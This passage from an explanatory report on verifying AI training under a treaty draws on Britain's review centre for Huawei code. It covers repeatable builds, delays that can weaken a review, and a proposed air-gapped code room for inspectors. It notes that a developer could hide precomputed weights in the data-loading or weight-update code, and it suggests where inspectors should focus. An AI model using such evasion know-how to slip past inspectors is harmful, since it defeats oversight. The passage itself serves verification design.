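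These findings are good evidence that outsiders can learn a great deal from code without taking it away. The reviewers found mostly carelessness, though, so it's unclear how well they would have detected a deliberately hidden function.

#### Matching the code to the product

The reviewers read the source code that programmers write, but telephone networks run binaries, which a computer makes from that code. If the reviewers can't produce the same binary from the code they were given, they may be reading a different version. Capacity Media reported that the National Cyber Security Centre wanted all Huawei products in Britain to have "repeatable builds", so that the reviewers' center could routinely check that the binaries matched. In 2020, ten years after the reviewers' center opened, Huawei met this standard for eight product builds. It promised that from that December, all official releases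 of the network products it sold in Britain would meet it too.

Matching code to a product would be even harder for an AI laboratory. A company can usually rebuild a program in minutes or hours, but rebuilding a model means training it again, which would occupy 50,000 chips for 35 days in the earlier example. Re-running a few segments of the training is the practical substitute. The test program is easier to match because it's small enough for both sides to build from source and compare the results, so a treaty should require repeatable builds for it from the start.

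#### How a company can slow a review

The center also showed that a review can be weakened even when nobody refuses access. Hardware arrived late for six of the nine requests the center made to Huawei in 2020, although the board found that this hadn't affected the center's work. A contractual matter limited the government's freedom to choose which products the center reviewed. American trade restrictions reduced the center's output, and Huawei had to move the center to a new subsidiary to keep it running. An AI treaty should therefore set deadlines for supplying code and equipment, and let inspectors choose what to review without the company's consent.

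### A code room at an AI laboratory

The British arrangement would need some changes for AI inspections. In Banbury, people cleared by the British government studied a foreign company's code in Britain, all year round. AI inspectors would be foreigners studying a local company's code, so the host would have more reason to worry about what they remember. They might also have only four days, which would give them less time to understand what they read.

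The host could provide a room with computers that have no network connection or usable ports. The inspectors could search and read the code for the training run under inspection, but not the rest of the company's software. They would take notes on numbered paper, and the escorts would check the notes for copied code before the inspectors left. The escort team's training specialist should stay in the room to answer questions and judge whether a request goes beyond the mandate.

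Inspectors couldn't read all of the training code. If it had 500,000 lines, four inspectors each reading 300 lines an hour for 32 hours would get through 38,400, or less than 8 percent. A map of the code would help them decide where to start, much as a block diagram does at a chemical plant. They should concentrate on the parts that load data and update the weights, where a developer could hide a file of precomputed weights. They should then watch host staff build that same code and use it to re-run a segment of the training run that the inspectors have chosen.
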